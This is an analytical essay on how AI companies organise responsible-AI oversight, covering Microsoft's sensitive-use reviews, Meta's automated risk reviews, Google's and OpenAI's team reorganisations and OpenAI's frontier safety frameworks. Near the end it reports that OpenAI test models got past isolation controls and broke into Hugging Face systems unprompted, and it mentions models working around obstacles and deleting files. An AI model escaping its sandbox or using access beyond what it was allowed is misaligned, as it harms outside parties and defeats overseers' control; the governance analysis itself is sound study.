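Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, argue that the power to warn is not control, and that the power to stop something is only a claim until somebody has used or tested it. A hub that has never refused anything may be powerless, or so influential that teams fix problems before it has to refuse. The researchers would distinguish these cases by counting how many decisions changed after somebody challenged them. They also want companies to record, before each decision takes effect, who challenged it and who made it, so that an executive who overrides a warning has to do so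 by name.

One model is the rocket launch, where a single "no-go" from any station holds the rocket. This rule suits rare launches with enormous stakes, but it would often delay everyday software releases unnecessarily. If five reviewers each wrongly object to 5% of sound releases, and their mistakes are independent, they will hold up about 23% of them.

At Microsoft, champions can only advise and escalate, while senior leaders make the final decision. The hub sits between them, and much of its influence seems to come from setting conditions. Microsoft said in its 2025 report that a sensitive-use review ends in requirements, which often go beyond the company's general rules.

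One example is Smart Impression, which drafts the summary of a radiologist's report. The draft might not match what the radiologist found. To meet the reviewers' requirements, the product team left the feature off by default and kept drafts out of patients' records until the radiologist had approved them. A simple yes or no from the hub would have been less useful, because these limits made a risky product worth having.

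A company can also limit who gets a product at first. Microsoft released Copilot Cowork to an early-access programme in March 2026 and made it generally available in June. In May, it offered Copilot Health only to selected adults in the United States. Microsoft doesn't make clear whether its reviewers required these limits or the product teams chose them.

### A police request, step by step

Microsoft describes one sensitive-use case in detail in its training unit on putting frameworks into action. A law enforcement agency wanted a face recognition system for three purposes: to check drivers' identities at traffic stops, to speed up check-in at prisons, and to verify prisoners' identities as they moved around inside. The case went through these steps:

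1. An employee submitted all three uses through a central reporting tool, which sends each report to the local champion.
2. The champion, the Office of Responsible AI and the account teams worked with the customer to assess the risks. At this stage the champion also looks for past cases that could settle the matter.
3. They escalated all three uses to the Sensitive Uses Working Group, part of the Aether Committee.
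4. The working group decided each use separately.

The group wouldn't support using the technology in traffic stops. It judged this use premature because neither the technology nor the arrangements around it could deal with the consequences of mistakes. Microsoft cites research showing that AI is more likely to misidentify women and members of minorities, which could lead to wrongful arrests. After Microsoft explained the problem, the customer dropped the idea.

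Microsoft agreed to help build a trial version for the two prison uses if people kept appropriate control of the system, the customer trained its staff, and the two sides exchanged feedback. The customer also had to come back to Microsoft before using the system for anything else.

Harder cases can go to the full Aether Committee and then to the Senior Leadership Team, but Microsoft doesn't say that the police request went that far. The working group was part of an advisory committee, but in this account the group made the decision, so it seems to have had what Aghion and Tirole call real authority without formal authority.

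The Biometric Update article *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech* calls what is probably the same case a veto. A California police department had asked for real-time face recognition through body-worn and dashboard cameras on patrol, and Microsoft had called this "premature".

The case shows that the process can end in a refusal, but an outside customer is probably easier to refuse than a product group. Microsoft lost some business by turning down the police. Rejecting the tutor's memory feature would mean telling colleagues that they had wasted months of work, and their vice president might sit on the Responsible AI Council.

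The process has changed since that case and now covers foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. Microsoft has received more than 1,900 submissions since 2019, nearly a quarter of them in the year to June 2026. Over 30% of that year's cases involved agents or similar autonomous features. Among the projects built for particular customers, nearly 21% were in healthcare and life sciences and 10% were in financial services.

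Microsoft publishes much less about outcomes. It acknowledges that it has advised some teams not to go ahead, but its 2026 report doesn't count refusals, delays or changed plans, so outsiders can't calculate the number that Rosenbacke and colleagues consider most informative.

### Sorting launches by risk

A hub can't study every launch closely, so it needs a way to sort them. In its filing for the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, Microsoft describes three categories of use. Restricted uses have specific limits that the Office of Responsible AI has set in advance. Sensitive uses go through extra steps after a team reports them. Unsupported uses are those that the system wasn't designed or tested for, or that customers should avoid. Product teams consider unsupported uses in their impact assessments.

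Restrictions save reviewers from repeating the same argument. When the European Union's AI Act banned practices such as social scoring, Microsoft added restricted uses to match. It also sent its engineering teams questions to find existing systems that might break the law, and experts followed up where the answers were unclear.

Sensitive uses are harder to sort because somebody has to recognise them. Suppose a company has 1,000 launches a year, and 50 of them are serious enough to need the hub's review. The company's representatives escalate 80% of the serious launches, which is 40, and 10% of the other 950, which is 95. The hub then reviews 135 launches, but 10 serious ones never reach it.

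If the representatives spot only half of the serious launches, the hub misses 25 of them. It also receives 15 fewer cases, so its staff may think things are improving.

The table adds a limit on how many launches the hub can review. When the hub receives more than that, it picks some to review without knowing which are serious.

| Serious launches escalated | Other launches escalated | Hub can review | Hub receives | Serious launches missed |
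|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 135 | 135 | 10 |
| 50% | 10% | 135 | 120 | 25 |
| 80% | 10% | 100 | 135 | 20 |
| 90% | 10% | 100 | 140 | 18 |
| 80% | 5% | 100 | 88 | 10 |

Hiring more reviewers doesn't help the company in the second row, because the 25 missed cases never reach the hub. When the hub is already full, training representatives to spot more of the serious cases only reduces the number missed from 20 to 18, because most of the extra cases join a queue that the hub can't clear.

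If a hub can review only 100 launches, teaching representatives what they don't need to escalate helps much more. Halving the unnecessary referrals brings the number of serious cases missed back down to 10 without adding reviewers. But representatives who are told to send less may also hold back serious cases. If they escalated only 60% of those, the hub would miss 20 again. A company therefore has to plan the hub's capacity and the representatives' training together.

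Decision rights determine what happens to launches the hub has no time to review. If the hub can only advise, and it has 135 referrals but capacity to review 100, the other 35 go out unreviewed. If launches need its approval, those 35 wait, and their product managers start to question the delay. The hub may then approve them after a quick look, which leaves the company little safer than releasing them without review.

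Random checks on launches that nobody escalated need large samples. In a sample of 100, the hub would expect to find about one serious launch if representatives escalate 80% of serious launches, and about three if they escalate half. The hub would need a larger sample, or several years of samples this size, to tell careful representatives from careless ones.

### Three lines of defence

Banks and many other companies use a model called the three lines of defence to assign responsibility for risk. Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, applies it to AI companies:

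- The first line owns the risk. It consists of the people who build and run the products, up to an executive such as the chief technology officer.
- The second line oversees the risk. Risk, legal and compliance staff help the first line with their expertise, and they also monitor and challenge it.
- The third line is internal audit, which checks the work of the other two and reports to the board of directors instead of to management.

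Embedded representatives fit best in the first line, since they usually work for the product group. The hub is harder to place. It oversees risk when it writes rules, trains people and questions their assessments. But when it builds a filter for the tutor, it is helping to make the product, which is first-line work.

A hub's decision rights also affect which line it belongs to. Schuett puts a legal team in the second line if it only advises, and in the first line if it is responsible for ensuring compliance. By the same test, a hub that gains the right to refuse a release moves towards the first line. Whoever decides on a release shares responsibility for the result, so somebody else should check the hub's decision too, even though the right to refuse makes the hub better at restraining product groups.

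A hub has a more serious conflict of interest when it both builds safeguards and judges them. If its filter misses a kind of bullying that is common among children, the hub's reviewer would have to report that her colleagues' work had failed, perhaps to the manager who approved it. She might also miss the problem if she learned to recognize bullying from the same guidelines that the filter's designers used.

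It is simplest to classify each task, rather than the whole team, as oversight or self-review. A hub oversees other people's work when it reviews the tutor team's instructions to the model, but when it reviews a filter it built, it is checking its own work and needs a separate reviewer. The hub could put builders and reviewers under different managers, or have another group test the filter. Microsoft's AI Red Team operates independently of product teams, but that doesn't make it independent of the central teams that build shared safeguards.

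Experts disagree about whether safety teams belong in the second line. Schuett advises AI companies not to give second-line duties to technical safety, ethics, policy or governance teams, because he thinks they rarely see themselves as responsible for managing risk. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) uses his model but allows the technical safety team to be in the second line, reporting to the board or its risk committee. Schuett's concern is weaker for a hub whose staff have already been given explicit responsibility for risk.

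There is little evidence that the model works. Schuett found no high-quality studies of whether it reduces risk, although 75% of the internal auditors familiar with the model in a 2015 survey worked for organisations that followed it. The evidence for internal audit alone is a little better. In a survey of 37 heads of internal audit in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a larger fall in risk than managers of unaudited ones, though their perceptions may not match the actual change in risk.

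Critics also object that putting several people in charge can leave nobody really in charge, and that overseers may see only what product groups choose to show them, as with the ten serious launches that never reach the hub in the escalation example.

Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, suggest that internal auditors could examine decision rights, release gates, escalation and the controls on overriding a decision. They expect such audits to cost less than audits of AI models and to stay useful for longer, because governance changes more slowly than the ways people attack a model. An auditor might take 20 launches that went ahead despite a reviewer's objection, and check who overruled it and why.

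Few AI companies have publicly committed to internal audit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the written commitments of 12 providers, and seven got 0% for internal audit. Microsoft scored highest, with 50%, for committing to "independent internal audit". A company with a low score could still be doing some internal auditing that it hasn't committed to in writing.

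### Meta's automated reviews

Meta, Facebook's parent company, has changed who decides on releases at a much larger scale. For years, human risk reviewers had to approve its product updates before they reached billions of users. In *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*, published by the American broadcaster NPR in May 2025, Allyn and Bond reported that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments.

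According to internal documents that NPR obtained, a Meta product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually receive an "instant decision" listing the risks and the requirements for addressing them. The team itself would then confirm that it had met the requirements. People would still review some projects, such as those with new risks, but no longer by default. Meta was also considering automating reviews in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people.

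The Information reported that Meta's privacy teams might also lose their authority to delay launches, according to EMARKETER's *Meta to automate risk assessments and project launch decisions, reducing human oversight*.

Meta told NPR that it was automating only "low-risk decisions", that people would still handle novel and complex issues, and that it was auditing the automated decisions. Rob Sherman, its deputy chief privacy officer, replied more fully in an interview with the privacy association IAPP, published as *Meta's risk evolution* (2025). In IAPP's summary, *Meta's risk assessment updates look toward holistic approach*, Sherman complained of "unfortunate mischaracterizations" by NPR and said that "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta". He said that people had written down in advance the decisions they were already making, and that the system applied these as rules. He added that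 it passed on to people any issue that it flagged or that the rules didn't cover.

Sherman confirmed the questionnaire and the instant decisions, so his reply is compatible with much of NPR's report. People can write every rule and still play no part in a particular launch. Meta's reviewers had been approving individual releases, but for most releases they would now only set conditions in advance.

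There is a good case for that change because teams learn the limits early, similar products get similar treatment, and reviewers have more time for difficult cases. Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for a decade, told NPR that automation could reduce duplicated work, though she thought people still needed to check it.

The weakness is that the product team both answers the questions and confirms that it has met the requirements. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, pointed out that most product managers and engineers aren't privacy experts, and that Meta judges its product teams partly on how quickly they launch. He had seen some earlier self-assessments turn into box-ticking that missed significant risks. If a team doesn't realise that a feature is risky, its answers may not lead the system to flag it.

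In October 2025 Meta cut more than 100 jobs in its risk organisation, according to The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025), which cites the New York Times. AI would now review low-risk updates, which people would audit later, and people would still review high-risk or novel products. Michel Protti, the executive in charge of the reviews, told staff that automation had produced "more accurate and reliable compliance outcomes".

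Radical Compliance cautioned in *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* that the published parts of Protti's memo mention automation but not AI, and that Meta may simply have outgrown some manual work. The cuts seem to have affected teams responsible for complying with Meta's 2019 privacy settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission. That settlement cost Meta $5 billion and requires independent audits every other year until 2039, so Meta's own staff aren't the only ones checking its compliance.

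By March 2026, AI was doing the first pass on most of the tens of thousands of risk and compliance reviews Meta carries out each year, according to Protti's *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* (2026). Experts check the AI's accuracy and concentrate on novel and high-impact cases, and manual review is meant to be "the fallback — not the default". The system also fills in forms and looks for problems while engineers are still writing code, which could catch some mistakes earlier than the old reviews did.

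Protti calls the results clear but gives no error rates. If Meta automated 18,000 reviews a year and the system wrongly passed a serious problem in just 0.5% of them, 90 such problems would reach users. A later audit could correct a badly chosen privacy setting but couldn't undo the harm to someone whose private messages had already leaked. Meta could show how well the sorting works by publishing how often its auditors find that a launch treated as low-risk needed human review before release.

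## Where the central team sits, and what happens when it is moved or broken up

A hub with the right to refuse a release can't use that right well if it learns about the release the day before. Moving the hub to another department can cause this problem, even if its decision rights stay the same.

### Access and independence

A hub needs access to the people building the system so that it can see plans, unreleased models and test results while changes are still easy to make. It also needs independence from anyone who gains from the system's release. Those people shouldn't set its staff's pay or priorities, or be able to suppress its findings.

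Getting both is hard because the people who know most about a product usually want to launch it. The table gives the likely position in four departments, though any of these can vary with a company's own arrangements.

| Hub's department | Access | Independence |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Sees new models early, but less of the finished products | Weak if its boss is judged on those models or decides what staff may publish |
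| Engineering | Sees plans and code, and can get changes made | Usually the weakest, since its boss has launches to deliver |
| Legal or compliance | Mostly sees what teams submit | Stronger, though staff may concentrate on what is illegal |
| Public policy | Often hears about products when they are nearly public | Free of launch targets, but not of the company's wish to look safe |

Public policy is the oddest of these places to put the hub. Suppose the hub finds that a new model gives useful help with making a pathogen. A product executive might worry about the launch date, while a lobbyist might worry more that the finding would leak and be used to argue for a law the company opposes. But a scandal would also make the lobbyist's job harder, so policy staff could help get the problem fixed, even if they resisted publishing the finding.

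A rough calculation shows whether a company should improve its hub's access or its independence. Suppose a hub in compliance learns of 30% of serious problems in time (its access) and presses 90% of those until somebody deals with them (its independence). It then gets 27% of all serious problems dealt with. Ten more percentage points of access would raise this to 36%, while ten more points of independence would raise it only to 30%. For a hub in engineering with the two figures reversed, improving independence would help more. Moving the hub from one department to the other would leave the result at 27%.

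A hub-and-spoke structure can avoid this trade-off, because embedded representatives can give the hub access to product teams while it sits further away. Microsoft seems to rely on this arrangement. In 2023 Crampton reported to Brad Smith, who also oversees the company's legal and public policy work, so her office belonged in the bottom half of the table. If the champions in Microsoft's product groups have no time for the work, the hub's distance from the products becomes a problem again.

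A senior backer can also make up for a team's bad position in the company, but only while the backer stays in post and remains interested. Kevin Bankston, a civil liberties lawyer, joined Meta in 2019, founded its AI policy team and helped to lead its new Responsible AI organisation on the product side. Bryant reports in *After Meta, Bankston furthers 'responsible AI development' with CDT* that Bankston took the job partly because he would work for Rob Sherman, the privacy executive who later defended Meta's automated reviews. Bankston credited Sherman with getting him the resources to build a team, which wrote clearer principles and clarified how Meta reviewed products.

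### Google's reorganisations

Google reorganised some part of its central responsible AI work five times between February 2021 and September 2026. Some moves brought staff closer to the people building models, and others took them further away.

The first followed a dispute about independence. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI research team, left in December 2020 after executives demanded that she retract a paper critical of Google's technology or remove the Google authors' names from it. She said Google had fired her by email, and Google said it had accepted her resignation. Two weeks later, a group of Google's AI researchers sent management demands for new policies and leaders.

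In February 2021 Google put Ethical AI and its other fairness teams under one vice president of engineering, Marian Croak, as Grant and Bass reported in *Google’s A.I. ethics team saga takes another turn* (2021). Her new centre covered machine learning, computer vision, language and the engineering of fairness products. Croak acknowledged that researchers were in conflict over whose definition of fairness or safety to use and wanted them to discuss it more diplomatically.

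The manager who had dismissed Gebru no longer oversaw the researchers. But Croak reported to Jeff Dean, the head of Google AI, so the team still worked under the executive responsible for the research it might criticise. As the single leader, Croak could settle disagreements between fairness teams, but she couldn't by herself protect a paper that Dean disliked.

**The move to compliance.** Google had a second central team, Responsible Innovation, which looked more like a hub. Jen Gennai founded it in 2018 to put the company's AI Principles into practice, with experts in ethics, human rights, user research and racial justice, according to Google's *Jen Gennai, Director of Responsible Innovation*. In 2022 Google expanded the team and moved it into the company-wide Office of Compliance and Integrity. The reason given in its *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022) was "more centralized governance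 across all Google product areas". Croak and Gennai introduced that update in a joint post in January 2023, each as the head of her own team.

Gennai's team also had something like spokes. By the end of 2022, 423 employees were "Principles Pioneers", up from 75 a year earlier. With their managers' approval, they spent up to a fifth of their working hours advising on the AI Principles and testing products for harms. But Google chose them to bring in underrepresented points of view, not to cover every product group.

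One case suggests that reviewers could still influence research. Reviewers of Google's image generators Parti and Imagen saw that pictures of people could lead to deepfakes and harmful stereotypes. Google blocked all images of people, even in internal tests. Researchers then generated 20,000 synthetic faces and showed that an existing classifier could recognise them. After that, Google allowed people in images as long as no face looked photographic, but it didn't release Imagen to the public at that point. The example comes from Google and doesn't show what happened when a product team was in more of a hurry.

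Google's *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* reports more than 500 reviews that year, more than double the number in 2022. Google's *An update on our work in responsible innovation* refers to "thousands" of reviews since 2019, so the two counts may cover different things. Google was also building the reviews into its general system for managing business risk, and some product areas had developed their own review processes with help from the central team.

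In January 2024 Gennai left her role, and Google moved 90% of Responsible Innovation into its trust and safety team, which handles abuse of Google's products and was part of the global affairs division. Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team* reports that employees doubted whether the company could keep its commitments, and that it was unclear who would do the reviews and how. Google replied that the work would continue and that it was bringing the team to the centre of its trust and safety efforts.

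Digital Watch reported that most product teams had never been required to consult Responsible Innovation, although Google wrote that it reviewed all generative AI projects. Voluntary review depends heavily on product teams knowing the reviewers and finding them useful. Moving the reviewers can damage those relationships, and product teams can stop asking for reviews without breaking any rule.

The new department was also busy with emergencies. The Star's *Google trims jobs in trust and safety* (2024) reports that Google cut fewer than ten jobs from a trust and safety group of about 250 that March, while asking its members to stand by over the weekend to deal with problematic outputs from Gemini, its main AI model. People who work on preventing problems can easily lose their time to incidents once they join a team that handles them, but no public evidence shows whether this happened to Gennai's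 former staff.

Gemini's best-known failure of that period was in generating images of people. Google paused the feature in February 2024 after it produced historically inaccurate pictures that sometimes replaced white people with people of other races. The split could have disrupted the final checks, but it came too late to affect Google's 2023 decision to offer realistic images of people, subject to testing and filters.

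In April 2024 Google moved the Responsible AI teams in its research division into Google DeepMind, the lab that develops Gemini. In a memo to staff, *Building for our AI future*, chief executive Sundar Pichai wrote that this would bring them "closer to where the models are built and scaled". He also mentioned the earlier transfers to trust and safety, where Google was investing in more testing. He expected the changes to make responsibility clearer and improve feedback between models, products and users.

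This is a good argument about access, because staff who see a model during training can ask for different data, whereas at launch they can mostly ask only for a filter. But the staff who moved joined a lab that had strong reasons to release models. Pichai also gave DeepMind the job of speeding up model development, and Google presented the whole set of changes as a way "to improve velocity and execution".

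Those reasons had grown stronger by 2026. That April Google co-founder Sergey Brin urged DeepMind to move faster as its rival Anthropic pulled ahead, according to a Reuters article in the Deccan Chronicle, *Inside The Google Executive Moves That Led To its Big AI Reshuffle* (2026). By August Google had delayed its next flagship Gemini model. That month Pichai and Demis Hassabis announced in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Hassabis would hand the daily running of DeepMind to Koray Kavukcuoglu, who would report to Pichai.

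Later in August the Wall Street Journal reported that Google would move DeepMind's AI responsibility team, about 90 people, out of the lab again and into global affairs, the division that handles lobbying and public policy. According to Drecksler's *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026), the reporter, Erin Woo, had seen the internal email. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) dates the transfer to early September.

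The team tested models for nuclear, biological and chemical risks and studied how chatbots affect people psychologically. According to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, team members told their managers they expected to see less of what Gemini's developers were doing, which would make it harder to know which research questions to ask. They also feared their research would become less independent. Some asked to transfer to research teams that were staying in DeepMind, and Google refused.

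Google answered that many of its teams work on AI safety and that bringing the responsibility teams together would strengthen "their ability to inform safety for our models and products". If trust and safety was still in global affairs, the transfer put DeepMind's responsibility staff in the same division as the former Responsible Innovation staff, which could reduce duplicated work. But Google didn't explain in its statement why being close to the models mattered less than it had two years earlier.

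The complaint about access seems stronger to me than the complaint about independence. Testers need to try a model before release and learn how its developers trained it, and people in another division have to ask for both. The move could make the team more or less independent. It no longer answers to executives under pressure to ship Gemini, but it now answers to executives who have to defend Google to governments. This change matters more for a study showing that chatbots harm some users than for a private warning about a biological risk, which both groups of executives would probably want to hear.

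All these objections were made before the transfer, so they are predictions. Google could answer them by publishing how long before each release the team receives the model and who can edit or hold back its findings.

### Redistribution or closure

A company that breaks up a central team usually announces that the work will continue elsewhere. Counting jobs doesn't show whether this is true. Every member of the team could stay at the company and do something else, or they could all leave while new people continue the work. A better test is whether four things still have an owner:

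- **Rules:** Who can change a requirement, or decide what it means when two product groups disagree?
- **Tools:** Who fixes a shared filter when somebody finds a way around it?
- **Budget:** Who can pay for a test that no product group wants to fund?
- **Decision rights:** Who can now stop a launch that the old team could have stopped?

An owner is a named person or team with enough time for the job. The company has redistributed the work if all four have an owner, and has closed the function if none do, even if nobody lost a job. A second check six months later is useful because new owners also leave.

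**Twitter** is the simplest case. Its ethics team worked on the machine learning models that choose and display posts. The team's director, Rumman Chowdhury, described a set of questions for sorting models into high, medium and low risk in a 2021 interview with Tech Brew, *A 'building the plane as you fly it' moment*. Her staff then tested the models with the people who ran them. The team was also preparing training for engineers, and had published its analysis of Twitter's photo cropping, along with the code, after users complained that the cropping favoured lighter-skinned faces.

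In November 2022, a week after Elon Musk bought the company, Twitter laid off about half its employees, including Chowdhury and nearly all of her team. Some transparency work continued, and the company published part of its recommendation code the following March. But releasing code doesn't replace testing by someone inside the company for bias in its models. Chowdhury had listed access to leadership first among the things such a team needs, and most of the leaders she had access to also left.

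Microsoft broke up its Ethics and Society team in two stages. Schiffer and Newton (2023), in *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*, reported that the team had about 30 people in 2020, including engineers, designers and philosophers. In October 2022 Microsoft moved most of them to other parts of the company, leaving about seven, whom it laid off in March 2023.

John Montgomery, the manager who announced the first cut, told staff that the team wasn't going away and that more of the work would happen inside product groups. He described heavy pressure from the chief executive and from Kevin Scott, the technology chief, to get OpenAI's latest models to customers quickly. Scott was co-chair of the Responsible AI Council in May 2023.

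Microsoft kept the Office of Responsible AI. Former members of the Ethics and Society team said their job had been to show product teams how the office's rules applied to a design, and to propose rules where there were none. Much of this work is now the job of champions. Microsoft added champions in 2023, but people who do this work part-time can't easily replace a team of full-time designers and engineers.

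**Meta** disbanded its Responsible AI team in November 2023, as The Information first reported. Most members moved to the group building generative AI products, and others to AI infrastructure. Meta said they would keep supporting responsible AI across the company. They probably gained access to the products that mattered most, but their new managers were responsible for shipping those products. It also wasn't clear who would look after models elsewhere in the company, such as those that deliver advertisements. Bankston's group had worked on the advertising models after the US housing department accused Meta of bias in its advertising system. Meta's separate privacy and risk reviews continued.

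**OpenAI** is a slightly different case because its Superalignment team did research and wasn't a hub for products. The company founded the team in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI much more intelligent than themselves, and promised the team 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then. Both leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the remaining members into other research teams. Leike wrote publicly that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported that OpenAI had never delivered the 20%.

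OpenAI gave responsibility for alignment research to another co-founder, John Schulman. He left for Anthropic less than three months later, so anyone who found in May that the work had an owner would have had to look for a new one in August.

The company has since reorganised several smaller teams:

- In October 2024 it dispersed AGI Readiness, which advised on whether OpenAI and the world were prepared for very capable AI. The team's leader, Miles Brundage, left the company, and its economists moved to the chief economist's group.
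- In September 2025 it moved about 14 people who shaped how its models behave into the larger team that trains models after their initial training. As at Google in 2024, the reason was to bring the work closer to model development.
- In February 2026 it broke up Mission Alignment, a group of six or seven people who explained the company's mission to staff and the public. The leader became OpenAI's chief futurist and the others moved to different teams.

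The second of these looks like redistribution, since the training team is an obvious owner for work on how models behave. The AGI Readiness case is more doubtful, because a product team can take over research on a particular model but is badly placed to advise that the whole company isn't ready. None of the three teams controlled releases, which OpenAI reviews through other bodies.

The table applies the test to the four main cases, as far as public information allows.

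| Team | Rules | Tools | Budget | Decision rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter's ethics team | No known owner | Engineers were building a self-assessment kit, which may have survived | Ended with the team | No known owner |
| Microsoft's Ethics and Society | Office of Responsible AI | Unclear | The team's own ended, but other responsible AI work still had funding | Office of Responsible AI and senior leaders |
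| Meta's Responsible AI | Probably the policy and privacy teams | Probably the generative AI group | No separate budget known | Privacy and risk reviewers |
| OpenAI's Superalignment | Not its job | Other research teams | The promised computing power had apparently never arrived in full | Not its job |

Microsoft comes closest to redistribution, largely because it had other central teams besides the one it closed, while Twitter comes closest to closure. The Superalignment case shows that a team can fail part of the test while it still exists, since a budget that never arrives is no more use than a cancelled one. It therefore makes sense to apply the test even to teams that nobody plans to close.

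The evidence for all these cases is uneven. Former employees have reasons to think their work was essential, and companies have reasons to say that nothing was lost. Outsiders can't see how well the functions worked beforehand. Press reports had described Meta's team as having little autonomy and needing long negotiations to get anything adopted, so breaking it up may have done less harm than the team's name suggests.

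### When safety becomes everyone's job

Companies often defend these break-ups by arguing that safety should be everyone's job. They have a good point, because a hub can't watch every design meeting, and a product group that leaves safety to specialists may stop thinking about it. Chowdhury herself wanted Twitter's engineers to assess their own models, and told Tech Brew that her team shouldn't be the only one testing for bias. But her approach still relied on a hub, since her team was writing the engineers' training.

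A job that belongs to everyone can easily go undone. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann analysed this problem in 1985 as the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose *N* product groups share a filter that needs fixing. Any group can fix it at a cost *c*, which gives every group a larger benefit *b*. Each would rather another group did the work, and none knows what the others will do.

Let *q* be the chance that any one group does nothing. A group that fixes the filter gets *b* − *c*. A group that waits gets *b* unless all the others wait too, so on average it gets *b*(1 − *q*^(*N*−1)). In a stable situation where all groups behave alike, these must be equal, which gives

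*q* = (*c*/*b*)^(1/(*N*−1))

The chance that nobody fixes the filter is *q*^*N*. Suppose the repair takes one week of work and saves each group five, so that *c*/*b* is 0.2. A group that used the filter alone would always fix it. With two groups, the chance that nobody fixes it is 4%. With ten groups it is about 17%, although the repair would save 50 weeks of work in total.

Real colleagues can talk to each other, so they may do better than this. They could agree that one group will maintain the filter, or share the cost of a person to do it. Either arrangement gives the filter an owner and begins to rebuild the hub.

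The model also assumes that every group benefits from the repair. If the harm falls mostly on people outside the company, *b* may be smaller than *c* for each group, so nobody fixes the filter even if the groups talk to each other. The incentives described earlier make this worse, because managers notice a late launch sooner than an unfixed filter.

Everyone in a company can share some safety work. Any engineer can notice and report that an AI tutor for children stores too much information, and more people looking will usually find more problems. Deciding whether to launch the tutor is different, because if ten people share the decision and none of them can be identified as responsible, the engineer has nobody to report the problem to.

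## Companies that build general-purpose models

In a hub-and-spoke structure, representatives embedded in each group look for problems in its product before launch. Companies that train general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks and run inside many products, also face problems that start before a product exists.

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes the models as running with reduced safeguards. They got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though nobody had told them to target it. The main model involved was a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). Because that model had no product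 group, there was no champion to refer it to a hub.

### Sorting risks by where they come from

A company can sort its risks by asking whether each one would go away if the same model were put in a different product, and whether it would go away if a different model were put in the same product. If only changing the model would remove the risk, it comes from the model. If only changing the product would remove it, it comes from the product. If either change would be enough, the risk comes from the two together.

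| Risk set by | Example | Natural owner |
|---|---|---|
| The model | It can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems | A central team that can hold back the model and require safeguards everywhere |
| The product | A children's tutor remembers what pupils say about home and has no delete button | The tutor's product group |
| Both together | A model that tends to work around obstacles runs in a coding assistant that can delete files | The product group, with a duty on the model's developers to disclose the tendency and work on it |

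The example in the top row is real. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) rated the company's Astra model "Critical" for cybersecurity because, with the right tools, the model can do what that example describes without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach that level.

It makes sense for a central team to own a misuse risk that several products share, because an attacker can choose whichever product is easiest to misuse. If ten product groups each build their own safeguard against requests for help with a cyberattack, and each safeguard independently has a 5% chance of a serious gap, the chance that at least one product has a gap is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, compared with 5% if they all use one such safeguard.

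The expected number of products with a gap is 0.5 in both cases, because a gap in the shared safeguard affects all ten products at once. Sharing the safeguard therefore doesn't change the expected amount of a harm like bullying, which falls on each product's own users. Sharing matters a great deal for harms where an attacker needs a gap in only one product. If the product groups also add their own safeguards, the chance that any product has gaps in both layers falls to about 2%.

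Many of the products built on these models also belong to other companies. OpenAI can't place a champion in a customer's engineering team, so it has to rely on the model, the service that runs it and conditions for access. It offers some advanced abilities only to people it has vetted, through its Daybreak programme for cyber defenders and its Rosalind programme for life scientists.

Combined risks are the hardest to assign because each side can reasonably blame the other. If the coding assistant deletes a customer's files, the product group can say that the model ignored an instruction, and the model's developers can say that nobody had to let it delete files. I would make the product group answerable for the launch, since it can remove that permission in an afternoon, while retraining may take weeks. The product group also has to tell the model's developers about the problem, because the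 same tendency will probably appear in other products. The developers have to warn the product group before they update the model, because its earlier tests may not apply to the new version.

Companies can also disagree about where a risk belongs. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, covers harmful manipulation, such as using a model to interfere in an election. OpenAI thinks monitoring after release often works better for this risk than testing the model beforehand. That is plausible, because a persuasive paragraph looks much the same in an influence campaign as in a school debate. A central team may be better placed than product groups to do this monitoring, because a campaign might spread across many accounts and several products, and only a central team would see all of it.

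### What OpenAI's documents show

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) organises the company's rules for severe risks around models. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of leaders from different parts of the company, reviews one report on what a model can do and another on its safeguards, and recommends which safeguards the model needs. Senior leaders can approve or reject its advice, though they may seldom reject it, and a committee of the board oversees their decisions.

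If a model reaches the Critical level during development, the framework requires safeguards at that point, regardless of release plans. These details may change, because OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its safety rules (eWeek, *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, 2026).

The *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how OpenAI meets laws in California and the European Union. It sorts models into three tiers of capability for cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of human control. If the remaining risk is too high, OpenAI doesn't deploy the model without further mitigations. OpenAI has treated a model as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule that out.

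The people who may propose changes to this framework include the Safety Advisory Group, the heads of safety systems and preparedness, the top security, compliance and legal officers, and executive leadership. The list doesn't include product groups separately. The framework doesn't show whether OpenAI embeds safety staff in product groups or training teams.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into three stages, with different safeguards at each:

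| Stage | How people use the model | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Training and testing in isolated environments | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Employees use it for real work | The model's own training to behave as intended, classifiers, monitoring |
| External deployment | Customers and the public use it | The same training, classifiers, investigation of misuse afterwards |

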